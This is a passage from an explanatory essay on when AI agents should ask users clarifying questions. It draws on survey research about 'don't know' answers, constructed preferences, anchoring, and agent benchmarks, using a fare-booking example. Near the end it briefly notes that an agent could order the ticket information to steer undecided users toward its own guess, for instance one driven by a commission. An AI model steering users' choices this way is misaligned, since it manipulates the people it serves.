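Users who don't know the answer may not guess at random. If all 40 of them say "refundable" because it sounds safer, they agree with the agent's own guess and VOI returns to 0.15. If they all say "cheapest", VOI drops to zero.

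### How often people answer without knowing

Survey researchers have measured how often people give opinions on things they don't know about by asking about obscure or fictitious laws. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the fictitious 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. The same year, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published results for obscure bills such as the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978. In both studies, about three in ten people gave an opinion when they were not offered a "no opinion" option. In Schuman and Presser's work, the share fell to roughly one in ten when the question included that option.

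In *Educated Don't Knows*, Smith compared the answers by education. Without the "no opinion" wording, less educated people answered more often, perhaps because they felt more pressure to hide their ignorance. With it, the gap shrank to less than two percentage points on each of three laws. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) repeated the experiment with three invented issues. They concluded that people answered largely because the form of the question and the way interviewers handled "don't know" pressured them to.

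In later polls, the share of people who gave an opinion on the fictitious Public Affairs Act depended on the wording and the setting. In 1995, the Washington Post told respondents that President Clinton wanted the act repealed, and 43% gave an opinion, with Democrats agreeing with Clinton and Republicans disagreeing (Brookings, *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*). In a British YouGov poll, only 18% gave an opinion, and they split evenly (Jones, *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*).

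Answers that split evenly may not be random guesses. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) argues that British respondents asked about an invented issue worked out what the question probably meant and answered through their party loyalties, rather than by a "mental coin flip". People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on the issue, and people who knew more about politics were less likely to. An agent's users may also answer from what they already believe, for instance by assuming that their employer prefers to save money. Their guesses would then lean towards "cheapest", which is the harmful direction for an agent that leans towards A.

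Nobody in these polls had anything to lose by guessing, whereas a traveller who guesses may have to pay for the wrong ticket, so users may guess less often when an agent asks. The effect of offering a "don't know" option probably carries over better to agents. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans online whether they supported or opposed eight real policies. Half the participants saw a "don't know" option. The other half could only skip questions, and skipped 10 out of 19,240. With the option, the share of non-answers rose from 0.05% to 15%, and it reached 38.5% on the estate tax. One participant, who saw the tax question both with and without the option, wrote to the researchers that the second answer should not count.

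For the fare question, VOI is 0.13 if three in ten users who don't know the answer guess and the rest volunteer that they don't know. If the question offers "not sure" and only one in ten guess, VOI is 0.14. If the screen has only two buttons and nearly all of these users click one, VOI is 0.07. A "not sure" option is therefore most valuable where users can't type their own reply.

### When "not sure" saves effort

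When a question offers a "not sure" option, people who know the answer may also click it, because it is quicker than thinking. Survey researchers call this satisficing. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, examined nine experiments in three household surveys and found that people with the least education were the most likely to choose the option. They concluded that it reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest, and many survey organisations stopped offering it.

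Elkjær and Wlezien think that advice went too far. They cite Luskin and Bullock, who found that "don't know" answers to factual questions usually reflect a real lack of knowledge. In their own experiment, people who were offered a "don't know" option and still answered were more confident, especially about the estate tax. The least informed participants split almost evenly over keeping that tax when they didn't have the option, but only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it when they did. This suggests that some of the answers given without the option were guesses.

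The totals across all eight policies allow a rough check. People who would have said "don't know" seem to have split about 57 to 43 when they had to choose, which is closer to a coin toss than the 69 to 31 split among those who answered despite having that option. Among better informed participants, offering "don't know" barely changed the balance of opinion, so some of them may well have used it to save effort.

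In the product-search study by Zou and colleagues, nearly one reply in ten was "not sure". Those replies took 10.8 seconds on average, longer than either right or wrong answers, so people seem to have tried to remember before giving up.

A "not sure" button can raise a question's VOI even if many users satisfice by clicking it when they know the answer. If a share t of the users who know the policy do this, VOI is 0.15 × (1 − t), which stays above the 0.07 of a question without the button until t reaches 53%. These users also spend less time on the question, which offsets a little of the lost value.

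### What "I don't know" tells the agent

A "not sure" reply can be evidence, though the analysis so far has treated it as uninformative. An employee whose company refuses to pay for cheap tickets has probably heard about the rule. Suppose 20% of users with such an employer say "not sure", compared with 60% of users whose employer has no such rule. The reply then lowers the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.44, and the agent should book the cheapest fare. If definite replies are right 95% of the time, VOI is 0.13 for an agent that draws this inference and 0.09 for one that ignores it. The inference changes the booking only if users without the rule say "not sure" more than p/(1 − p) times as often as users with it, or 2.3 times at p = 0.7.

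Bıyık and colleagues built a similar inference into their robot by adding an "About Equal" reply. A parameter δ sets the smallest difference a person can notice. With δ = 1, two equally good options get this reply 46% of the time, while options whose values differ by 3 get it only 10% of the time. The robot therefore learns from "About Equal" that the person values the two options similarly. In simulations, adding the reply also reduced the number of wrong answers.

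An agent can't infer from "not sure" that a user has no strict requirement if users' ignorance is unrelated to what they need. The wrong voltage will destroy a charger even if its owner doesn't know the right one, and a new employee may not have read a strict travel policy that applies to them. If users with and without such a policy are equally likely to say "not sure", an agent that switches to the cheapest fare after this reply is right 30% of the time instead of 70%, an average loss of 0.4.

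"Not sure" may also mean that the user knows the facts but is torn. Smith separated this from not knowing in American election surveys from 1956 to 1960. Less educated people were over three times as likely as college graduates to say they had no opinion, but slightly less likely to choose "not sure, it depends". An agent can make the same distinction by offering "I don't know" and "It depends" as different replies. A search may help if the user picks "I don't know", but if the user picks "It depends", the agent should ask what the choice depends on.

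### When the user says "you decide"

A user who says "you decide" hands the decision to the agent, which is easy to confuse with not knowing the answer. For example, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a simulated inattentive user who might say either "I don't remember exactly" or "Just go with your best guess", and they counted both as dismissals.

The reply may mean that the user hardly cares. If the wrong ticket is worth 0.8 to this user instead of 0, booking A immediately has an expected value of 0.94. Even a perfect answer could then add only 0.06, barely more than the 0.05 lost by asking another question. Or the user may care a great deal and trust the agent to know more about tickets. In that case the wrong ticket is still worth 0, and the agent should put more effort into finding the right one. The agent can judge which meaning is more likely partly from what it asked about. For example,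 few people are indifferent to losing their files.

When a user replies "You decide", the agent can reasonably pick any option it has just described. If it offered a €100 ticket and a €130 refundable one, it may spend €130, but it may not buy a €400 business-class seat or add insurance it never mentioned. It also should not record the choice as the user's preference for later trips, because the user did not express one.

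A reply of "you decide" cannot settle a question of fact. If the employer refuses to pay for cheap tickets, the user's permission to choose one doesn't change that. The reply also doesn't change the possible losses. If the agent asks whether to delete the folder of old drafts and the user says "you decide", the expected loss is still 2 for deleting it and 0.9 for keeping it, so the agent should keep it. A confirmation request is meant to get the user's approval of a specific action, and a user who says "you decide" has not given it.

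### Choosing questions people can answer

An agent that assumes users know everything will ask the question whose correct answer is most informative, even if few people can give that answer. Asking about the employer's policy is worth 0.30 if the answers are perfect. The earlier question about whether the trip is for work is worth only 0.08, but nearly everyone can answer it.

| How users answer the policy question | Policy question | "Is this trip for work?" |
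|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the policy and reports it correctly | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 60% know, the rest admit ignorance | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 60% know, the rest guess | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 30% know, the rest admit ignorance | 0.075 | 0.08 |

The easier question is worth slightly more in the last two rows. The "not sure" button therefore affects which question the agent should ask, as well as what the answer is worth.

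The information-gain method of Bıyık and colleagues favours easier questions because it models how confidently people can answer. Their user study compared it with volume removal, the popular method whose questions can have nearly identical options. Fifteen people used two simulations, and 12 watched a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, mixed at random. People reported that they could not tell the options apart in several volume-removal questions. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the system learned from the information-gain questions.

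The researchers also proved a stopping rule. The robot subtracts a cost from each question's information gain and stops when no result is positive. Looking one question ahead is enough because information has diminishing returns, so a question never gains value from the ones that follow it. VOI does not have diminishing returns. In the earlier example with p and r both at 0.7, one answer was worth nothing but a pair was worth 0.084. An agent that looks one question ahead with VOI may therefore stop too early, while an agent that uses the researchers' rule for bookings may ask questions whose answers never change a booking.

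*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a successor study, chooses questions in the same way. Both methods depend on an accurate model of the person, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. Their model also predicts more hesitation when the options are closer in value. It would rate the policy question as easy because the two answers lead to clearly different tickets, even though 40% of users don't know which answer is true. When an agent asks about a missing fact, it needs a separate estimate of how many people know the answer.

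### A user with incomplete and outdated records

*The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested an agent on users who lack facts or hold the wrong ones. Each user described a problem in operations research, the mathematics of planning things such as production and deliveries. The descriptions contained mistakes, such as a wrong budget or a missing constraint, and the agent had to correct them before another model solved the problem. In 323 of 414 test cases, the description did not contain enough information to correct every mistake.

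A program with fixed rules played the user, behaving in six different ways for each of the 323 cases. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, could ask up to five times.

| First reply | Reply when asked again | Descriptions repaired, of 323 |
|---|---|---|
| All requested facts, from current records | Not needed | 296 |
| Only some of the facts | The current records | 295 |
| Remembered claims with no clear source | The current records | 296 |
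| An outdated or mismatched record | The current record | 291 |
| Conflicting current and outdated claims | Which record takes precedence | 287 |
| The facts are unavailable | The same | None; the agent referred all 323 to a person |

The agent did almost as well with flawed first replies as with complete ones, using 1.8 exchanges on average across the first five rows. It recognised weak answers and asked again, and it did not invent facts when nobody could supply them. But asking again worked because the simulated user always had the right record and produced it the second time. A person who remembers the wrong date and has nothing to check it against will repeat it. The replies also included their sources, which helped the agent notice an old record. Real users rarely give sources, so an agent may need to ask where a figure comes from.

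Most of the failures came after the agent had the facts it needed. It recovered 98% of the missing facts but fully repaired only 91% of the descriptions, often because it introduced a new error or removed something correct while editing. Value-of-information models assume that the agent makes the best use of each answer, but this agent lost some of that value when it used the answers.

She and colleagues also combined recorded results to estimate how clarification from the fully cooperative user would affect the final solutions. When the agent decided which of the 414 descriptions needed clarification, the estimated number of correct solutions rose from 195 to 303. It chose 320, so it gained about one correct solution for every three users it would have questioned. The estimate assumes that unnecessary questions did no harm.

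### Asking or looking it up

Sometimes the agent already has the answer. In 91 of the 414 descriptions, the agent could make every correction from the text alone, for instance because another sentence gave the exact figure for a doubtful total. The agent recognised 57 of these and would have questioned the user unnecessarily about the other 34. It also went ahead without asking in 37 cases where the description lacked something it needed. It still reached a correct solution in 18 of those, compared with 40 of the 57 where going ahead was justified.

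When the fact is in a record elsewhere, the agent can compare a search with a question. Suppose it can find the employer's policy 80% of the time, what it finds is right 95% of the time, and a search costs 0.01. Searching then has a value of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 and a net value of 0.19, compared with 0.10 for asking a user who admits ignorance. The agent can also do both:

| Order | Net value |
|---|---|
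| Search, then ask if the search fails | 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.21 |
| Ask, then search if the user is "not sure" | 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.18 |

These figures are based on the assumption that users are as likely to know a policy the agent can't find as one it can find. Searching first is better as long as the penalty for a search is below about 0.07. The penalty could be that high if the agent has to read private email, which a user may mind more than a short question.

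An outdated record can make searching worth less than asking the user. If the only policy the agent finds is three years old and has a 75% chance of still being right, the search is worth just 0.04. The agent can still use the document to ask an easier question, because a user who can't say what the policy requires may well know whether the company has changed it since.

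## What if the user has no preference until the question is asked?

An employer's travel policy exists whether or not the user has read it, so an agent can search for it. But suppose the user is paying for the trip, has never had to cancel a flight, and has never considered whether a refundable ticket is worth an extra €30. The answer isn't in any email, past booking, or memory of the user's. If the agent asks "Refundable or cheapest?", the user will probably still click one.

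The VOI formula still works when the user doesn't know a fact, because one of the fares is right and the agent only has to lower its estimate of how often the reply will match it. When the user has not formed a preference, neither fare is right yet, so the 0.7 that the agent gives the refundable fare (A) can't be the probability that the user wants it. At most, it is the probability that the user would want that fare after some thought, which means little until someone specifies what kind of thought. The calculations below define the right ticket as the one the user would stand by after seeing real options.

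### The theory of constructed preference

Slovic's 1995 review of the evidence, *The Construction of Preference*, opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, which Tversky and Thaler had earlier applied to preferences. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. A standard VOI model assumes a user like the second umpire, who knows their own preferences directly. An agent that sets r below 1 allows for a user like the first, who has a preference but may misperceive it. Slovic thought the evidence best fitted the third umpire, which would mean that people form their preferences when asked for them.

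He limits the claim to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job, a home or a surgical treatment. People facing these decisions work out their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". For instance, they may start from a number in front of them and adjust it, or pick the option that is best on the most important feature. The claim does not cover habitual choices, such as always booking an aisle seat.

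In 1991, Baruch Fischhoff asked how fully formed people's values are before they are questioned about them. Some researchers assume that a person has a ready answer to almost anything, while others assume that people hold a few basic values and have to derive the rest when someone asks. Bettman, Luce and Payne described in 1998 how shoppers work out their preferences with limited time and attention. Shoppers want a good choice, but they also want one that takes little effort, spares them unpleasant trade-offs and is easy to justify. A booking screen that shows prices in large type may therefore favour the cheapest ticket by making it easier to justify.

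Slovic's evidence comes mostly from preference reversals. In one experiment, people chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. No value of r can reconcile 67% with 4%, because nobody can say which of the two methods measures the preference wrongly.

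In a Las Vegas casino, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safer of two bets then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections to results of this kind, including the possibility that participants behave oddly around psychologists. They designed an experiment to address them all and still found these reversals. Later researchers did eliminate the reversals, but in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that someone who books three flights a year mostly lacks.

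### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 MBA students six products with an average shop price of about $70. For each product, students wrote down whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. The answers could cost them money, because a random device chose which of the two would determine whether a sale went ahead.

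| Last two digits | Cordless keyboard | Rare wine | Belgian chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $16.09 | $11.73 | $9.55 |
| Middle fifth | $29.27 | $18.09 | $12.45 |
| Highest fifth | $55.64 | $37.55 | $20.64 |

Students with high digits offered two to three and a half times as much as students with low digits. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the rare wine above an average one. Ariely and colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that a person starts with a wide range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for the average wine. A question about $25 falls inside that range, so the person has to choose an answer, which then becomes a precedent. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for the average bottle will pay more for the rare one. Their later choices look as orderly as if they came from a fixed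 preference.

An agent that checks its users for consistency would therefore find nothing wrong. The same pattern appeared in the cancer-testing study, where almost everyone repeated their yes or no but only a third repeated the exact price. The fare question depends on the less stable kind of answer, an amount of money. Almost everyone would take the refundable ticket at equal prices, but the agent needs to know whether being able to cancel is worth €30, and the social security numbers changed the amounts people gave.

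Unfamiliarity with the products doesn't fully explain the result. In a second experiment, 132 people at MIT listened to 30 seconds of an unpleasant high-pitched sound, so they knew what they were pricing. Ariely and colleagues asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would for 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear sounds of different lengths. On average, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents, the 50-cent group for 60, and the group given no figure for 44.

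### How well anchoring has held up

Other researchers have had mixed success repeating these experiments. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, reran the sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The higher anchor raised asking prices by 29%, about half the original effect, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The difference disappeared when they stopped capping answers above 100 cents.

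The averages also suggest that the order of the sounds affected the prices. Half the groups priced the shortest sound first and half the longest. With each anchor, and with none, the groups that began with the longest sound asked for less. The overall difference was about a quarter, or 6 cents, slightly more than the 5.6 cents between the two anchor groups. But each group had only 17 to 20 people, so the order effect is no more certain than the anchoring effect.

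Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the Bologna data were too noisy to count as a failure. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to reduce them, and the results were compatible with either no effect or a sizable one.

The evidence on ordinary products is similarly divided. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*, found "very weak" anchoring effects on the prices of common goods and none on those of lotteries. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports strong effects in three experiments with 392 people. Yoon and colleagues suspected that Fudenberg's team found little effect because its participants drew their anchors from a computer and could see that they were random. But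 neither the source of the anchor (a computer or a social security number) nor the setting (a classroom or a laboratory) explained the difference. Anchors had more effect when they fell within the range of prices that people would consider paying.

The largest review, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers all kinds of judgement, not only prices. It combined 2,601 estimates and found a large average effect, even after allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect was smaller or absent when people had money at stake or knew that the anchor was random.

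Ariely's record is another reason to rely on the replications. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that a journal withdrew a 2002 paper on deadlines that he co-wrote, after evidence that someone had tampered with its data. The evidence came from Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who had defended the anchoring result. Ariely has said he is not sure how it happened. This was his second retraction. Neither concerns the anchoring paper, but the data from that paper's experiment with sounds are lost, so nobody can recheck them.

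An agent should therefore expect a number in its question to influence the answer, though probably by less than the original experiments suggest. The €30 in "Would you pay €30 more to be able to cancel?" is relevant and plausible, which makes it a stronger anchor than random digits. Some of its influence is reasonable, since the user can infer from it roughly what cancellation rights cost. If €30 is the real difference between the two tickets, the agent has to mention it anyway, but it should not test the user with €80 first.

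### Discovering a preference instead of building one

Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that researchers had overstated how much people construct their preferences when asked. In his view, people also have stable dispositions to like or dislike things, including things they have never come across. Such a disposition may stay dormant until the right product appears. A traveller who has never considered cancellation terms may be prone to worry about losing money, and seeing both tickets would bring this out. The question would then reveal something that was already true of the user, but only if the user saw the tickets.

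The two views are hard to tell apart in work on meeting scheduling. In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that proposes meeting times and revises them when the organiser objects. People often worked out what they wanted by reacting to a proposal. For example, someone might realise they want a 15-minute break only after seeing more than two hours of meetings in a row. Lawless and colleagues describe this as constructing a preference, but Simonson could say the person had always disliked long runs of meetings and only now had a reason to mention it.

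One way to tell whether examples uncover a preference or help create it is to vary what people see. If a traveller ends up with the same ticket whichever examples the agent shows and in whatever order, the preference was stable; if the choice changes with the display, the display helped create it. By this test, the students who priced the wine had a stable view of which bottle was better but a less definite idea of what it was worth. The same person may therefore have some preferences that exist before the question and others that the question helps create.

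The agent's next step is the same whether the user has to build a preference or discover an existing one, because a bare question is not enough in either case. The two cases differ in how much the agent can influence the result.

### A model of users who need help to answer

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) turned these ideas into a user model called COPREF. Items have a set of features F, such as price, fabric and neckline. At turn t of the conversation, the user's preference state S_t is the subset of features they have an opinion on so far. Most earlier work assumes an "expert" user, for whom S_t contains every feature from the start. An agent facing an expert user should ask as many questions as it can. A COPREF user starts with only a few opinions and forms others in response to certain things the agent says.

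The right kind depends on the feature. Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories from economics that originally described whether a buyer can judge a product's quality before buying it, only after using it, or not even after using it.

| Kind of feature | What the user needs | What the agent should do | Example for a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Only to hear the question | Ask a clarifying question | Morning or evening departure |
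| Experience | To see real options | Show examples | How short a connection feels too tight |
| Credence | Knowledge of the subject | Give a technical explanation | A refund in cash or in airline credit |

Examples and explanations can also bring out an opinion on a search feature, but a question does nothing for the other two kinds.

To test the model, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person saw ten questions, one per feature, and could answer directly, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Those who asked for help then got another chance to answer. Nobody answered all ten questions directly, although 28% said they were very familiar with sweaters. Across the ten questions, 56% of people asked for only one kind of help and 44% asked for both. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an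 explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone.

These percentages probably overstate how often people formed a preference they would keep. Saracay and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't blank, and someone who has just asked for examples may feel obliged to type something. The surveys on fictitious laws showed how readily people do that. The experiment also didn't include people who were asked a second time without help, so it can't show how much of the 85% the examples produced.

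The COPREF paper acknowledges two simplifications, which make its simulated users easier to help than real ones. A simulated user forms a preference after a single suitable message, whereas a real one might look at examples and only then realise that they need an explanation. Once formed, a simulated user's preference never changes or fades.

COPREF also assumes that the user has a particular item in mind from the start, without being fully aware of it, and that its features determine every preference they will express. The agent can speed up the discovery but can't change the outcome, so a misleading first example or a high opening price would do the user no harm. Despite the name, short for "co-constructed preferences", this assumption is closer to Simonson's view than to Slovic's.

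### What happened when agents met these users

COSHOP is a benchmark built on the model. It has 300 simulated users shopping for clothes, films or books, each based on the records of a real person. The target is an item that person bought or rated highly. A user buying clothes starts with opinions on about 4 of the roughly 37 features that apply, and a user choosing a film starts with opinions on 2 of 88. The agent can talk to the user for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue on its own and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the features they have an opinion on by then. The agent and user succeed if the user picks the target.

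Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time with COPREF users.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Part of the drop occurs because the user states only a few preferences at first, which would be a problem even if questions could recover the rest. To measure the remaining drop separately, Saracay and colleagues made every feature a search feature, meaning that asking was enough to learn the user's preference. GPT-5.2 then scored 57.0% on average, and its score fell by about half, to 27.7%, when some features needed examples or explanations.

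GPT-4.1 mini, one of the smaller models, did best on films and books. It used all five turns and showed more examples than any other model, and its users ended with the most complete preferences. GPT-5.2 searched the catalogue far more thoroughly but ended 37% of conversations after two turns. It used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already said clearly.

None of the models gave technical explanations unprompted, although their instructions summarized the three kinds of feature, so no user formed an opinion on a credence feature during a conversation. The examples often failed too, because the agents described them using only terms the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with full catalogue entries, GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%. Giving agents the user's past ratings made little difference.

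That improvement may not carry over to people. A simulated user forms an opinion on every search or experience feature in a catalogue entry, however long, while a human shopper would skim it. The benchmark also categorises features roughly. It compares a person's past purchases with the catalogue and treats a feature as a credence feature if it is rare or the person seldom chose it. By that rule, a book's author is a credence feature for every user, though many readers start by looking for an author. The fall from 94.3% to 27.6% is good evidence that these agents, none of them among the newest, relied too much on questions, but it does not measure how often real shoppers lack preferences.

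### The fare question for an undecided user

Suppose none of the users has thought about cancellation. As before, after seeing real options, 70 of 100 would stand by the refundable ticket and 30 by the cheapest. In the worst case, a user asked without seeing those options clicks whichever button comes first, though real users are unlikely to be that passive.

If the agent puts the buttons in random order, half of the users in each group reply "cheapest". The replies don't indicate which ticket users would stand by, so their VOI is zero and asking results in a net loss of 0.05. An agent that follows the replies gets half the bookings right instead of 70%, for a total loss of 0.25. If it always lists "cheapest" first, only 30% are right and the total loss is 0.45. If it always lists "refundable" first, every reply matches its guess and 70% of the bookings are still right, but the agent records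 100 stated preferences that none of the users hold.

Now suppose the agent shows two real tickets, one for €100 that the user can't cancel and one for €130 with a full refund. If this works for 85% of users, and the agent books A for the rest, then

VOI = 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.255

Reading two sets of terms takes longer than clicking a button. If the reading reduces the value by 0.10, twice as much as a question does, the net value is 0.155.

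Some users may need an explanation first, perhaps because they don't know that many "refundable" tickets return only airline credit. If explanations work 75% of the time, VOI is 0.225, or 0.075 after subtracting a cost of 0.15. The success rates come from sweaters and the costs are guesses, but acts can be compared the same way for any task. Each act's net value is the chance that it enables the user to answer, multiplied by the value of a perfect answer, minus the act's cost.

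The more confident an agent is in its guess, the less it has to gain from explaining, showing examples or asking, and the most burdensome of these stop being worthwhile first. Explaining is worthwhile up to a confidence of p = 0.80, and showing examples up to about 0.88. Asking is worthwhile up to 0.95, but only for users who already have a preference.

Usually the agent won't know whether the user already has a preference. It can ask a question with a third button, "Show me the difference", or it can show everyone both tickets without asking first. The table gives the net value of each approach, assuming that users with a preference always answer correctly and that users without one press the third button if it is available.

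| Users who already have a preference | Two buttons | Two buttons plus "Show me" | Show both tickets at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Half | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Showing the tickets immediately is better when most users are undecided, and the third button is better when most have made up their minds. The two-button question is worse than both in every row. When half the users are undecided, it is worth no more than booking the refundable fare without asking, so an agent that can only ask or proceed would gain nothing by asking. An agent that can also show and explain the tickets would gain 0.18.

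### When no yardstick can be agreed

All of these figures assume that each user would stand by one ticket, but users who construct their preferences when asked may not. Suppose that of the 85 users in 100 whom the examples help, 17 would stand by the cheapest ticket if they saw the prices first and the refundable one if they saw the cancellation terms first. The other 68 would choose the same ticket either way, and showing them both tickets corrects the booking for 30% of them, a gain of 0.204.

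If the agent shows prices first, the 17 users choose the cheapest ticket instead of the refundable one it would have booked. VOI is 0.374 if we treat their prices-first choices as correct, since the switch adds 17 correct bookings, but 0.034 if we treat their terms-first choices as correct, since it then adds 17 mistakes. After subtracting the cost of 0.10, showing the tickets is worth either 0.27 or −0.07. More data about these users wouldn't settle which value is right, because they have told the agent everything there is to know.

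The agent can avoid the dispute by showing the terms first. The 17 then choose the refundable ticket, which the agent would have booked for them anyway, so VOI is 0.204 by either standard and the net value is about 0.10. But this works by steering undecided users towards the agent's guess. If that guess reflected a commission on more expensive tickets, the calculation would look just as good.

Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suspected that in such cases "there exists nothing to be maximized", because people have many goals that no common scale can measure. If Krantz is right, VOI is undefined for these users, not just unknown. We can still judge how the agent helped them decide. Slovic compares this kind of help to the work of architects, who build something defensible, rather than that of archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. He also cites the philosopher Douglas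 MacLean, who argues in discussing informed consent that doctors who help patients form a preference should do so consciously and without dominating them.

For the fare agent, this could mean giving the price and the cancellation terms equal prominence, varying the order between users, and leaving out tickets that serve only to make another look good. If a user seems undecided, the agent can show the same two tickets in reverse order and see whether the user makes the same choice. It can still apply VOI to whatever the user had decided before the conversation, such as the day of the flight, and it should still weigh the user's time when deciding whether to ask a question.

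## What if the question changes what the user wants?

Unlike the undecided users, some users already want the refundable ticket (A), but they may stop wanting it because the agent asked. The question "Is being able to cancel worth €30 to you?" draws attention to the €30, and a user who would happily have booked A may choose the cheapest ticket (B) instead. The user's answer is truthful, but it describes a preference that the question helped to produce.

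### How much questions change what people do

In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Nearly half said they would. When later asked to collect, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not. Sherman called such predictions self-erasing errors, because people overestimate their generosity and then act more generously, which makes the prediction less wrong. Psychologists now call this the question-behaviour effect.

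Shopping shows the same effect. *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) found that people who were asked a question such as "How likely are you to purchase an automobile?" went on to buy more cars than people who weren't asked. The same was true of personal computers. *The Mere-Measurement Effect* (Morwitz and Fitzsimons, 2004) describes a follow-up in which a question that named no brand also changed which brand people bought. Existing owners became more likely to buy their own brand again, and first-time buyers more likely to pick a market leader.

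In one experiment, 285 American students received information about five Canadian chocolate bars that no shop near them sold. Each student wrote a sentence or two about why they liked or disliked one of the bars. Some also answered a general question about how likely they were to try a Canadian bar. Those students were more likely than the others to pick bars they already liked and avoid bars they disliked. The question seems to bring existing attitudes to mind. For most users of the fare agent this would be harmless, since someone who leans towards the refundable ticket would lean further. But a question can cause trouble when it brings to mind a reason against that ticket, such as the price.

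Reviews have found much smaller effects than Sherman did. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests with almost 55,000 participants. The average effect was d = 0.24, where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations and 0.2 counts as small. The effect was larger for purchases (0.34) than for acts that help others, such as giving blood (0.19), and larger in the laboratory (0.38) than in the field (0.17). But less precise studies tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if studies that find nothing often go unpublished. A correction that added 18 hypothetical missing studies lowered the average to 0.15.

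Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an average effect of only 0.06 across 43 randomised trials with more than 100,000 people. The average was 0.09 in the 37 trials without a plan registered in advance and −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, in the six with one. Results varied among those six, however, and trials with a low overall risk of bias still averaged 0.07. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on the review by Wood and colleagues, called the case for using such questions in public health limited.

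The health trials may understate the effect of an agent's question, because Wood and colleagues found larger effects when less time passed between the question and the behaviour, and a booking agent acts within seconds of the reply.

### What breaks in the calculation

Suppose the question causes 20% of the users who wanted A to switch to B, and nobody switches from B to A. Everyone then answers truthfully, and the agent books the option each user names.

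| Users, out of 100 | Ticket booked | Right by wants before the question | Right by wants after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 who wanted A throughout | A | Yes | Yes |
| 14 who moved from A to B | B | No | Yes |
| 30 who wanted B throughout | B | Yes | Yes |

Without asking, the agent would have booked A for everyone and been right 70 times. When it asks, it is right 100 times if judged by what users want after the question, a gain of 0.30, and 86 times if judged by what they wanted before it, a gain of 0.16. Subtracting the 0.05 penalty for asking leaves a net gain of 0.25 or 0.11.

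The proof that free information cannot hurt assumes that the agent's beliefs after the answer average to its belief beforehand. Here they average to 0.56 instead of 0.70, because the question changed the state as well as the agent's belief about it. Jensen's inequality still applies, but to an average belief of 0.56, so it guarantees only that using the answer is at least as good as ignoring it once the agent has asked, and asking could still be worse than not asking.

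Let m be the share of A-wanters whom the question moves, and r the accuracy of answers about what users want afterwards. Judged by those later wants,

gain from asking = max(r, p(1 − m), 1 − p(1 − m)) − p

With p = 0.7 and m = 0.2, the gain from an answer no better than a coin toss is 0.56 − 0.70 = −0.14. With r = 0.65, the gain is −0.05. An agent that reasoned perfectly and knew both numbers would not ask this question even if it took none of the user's time.

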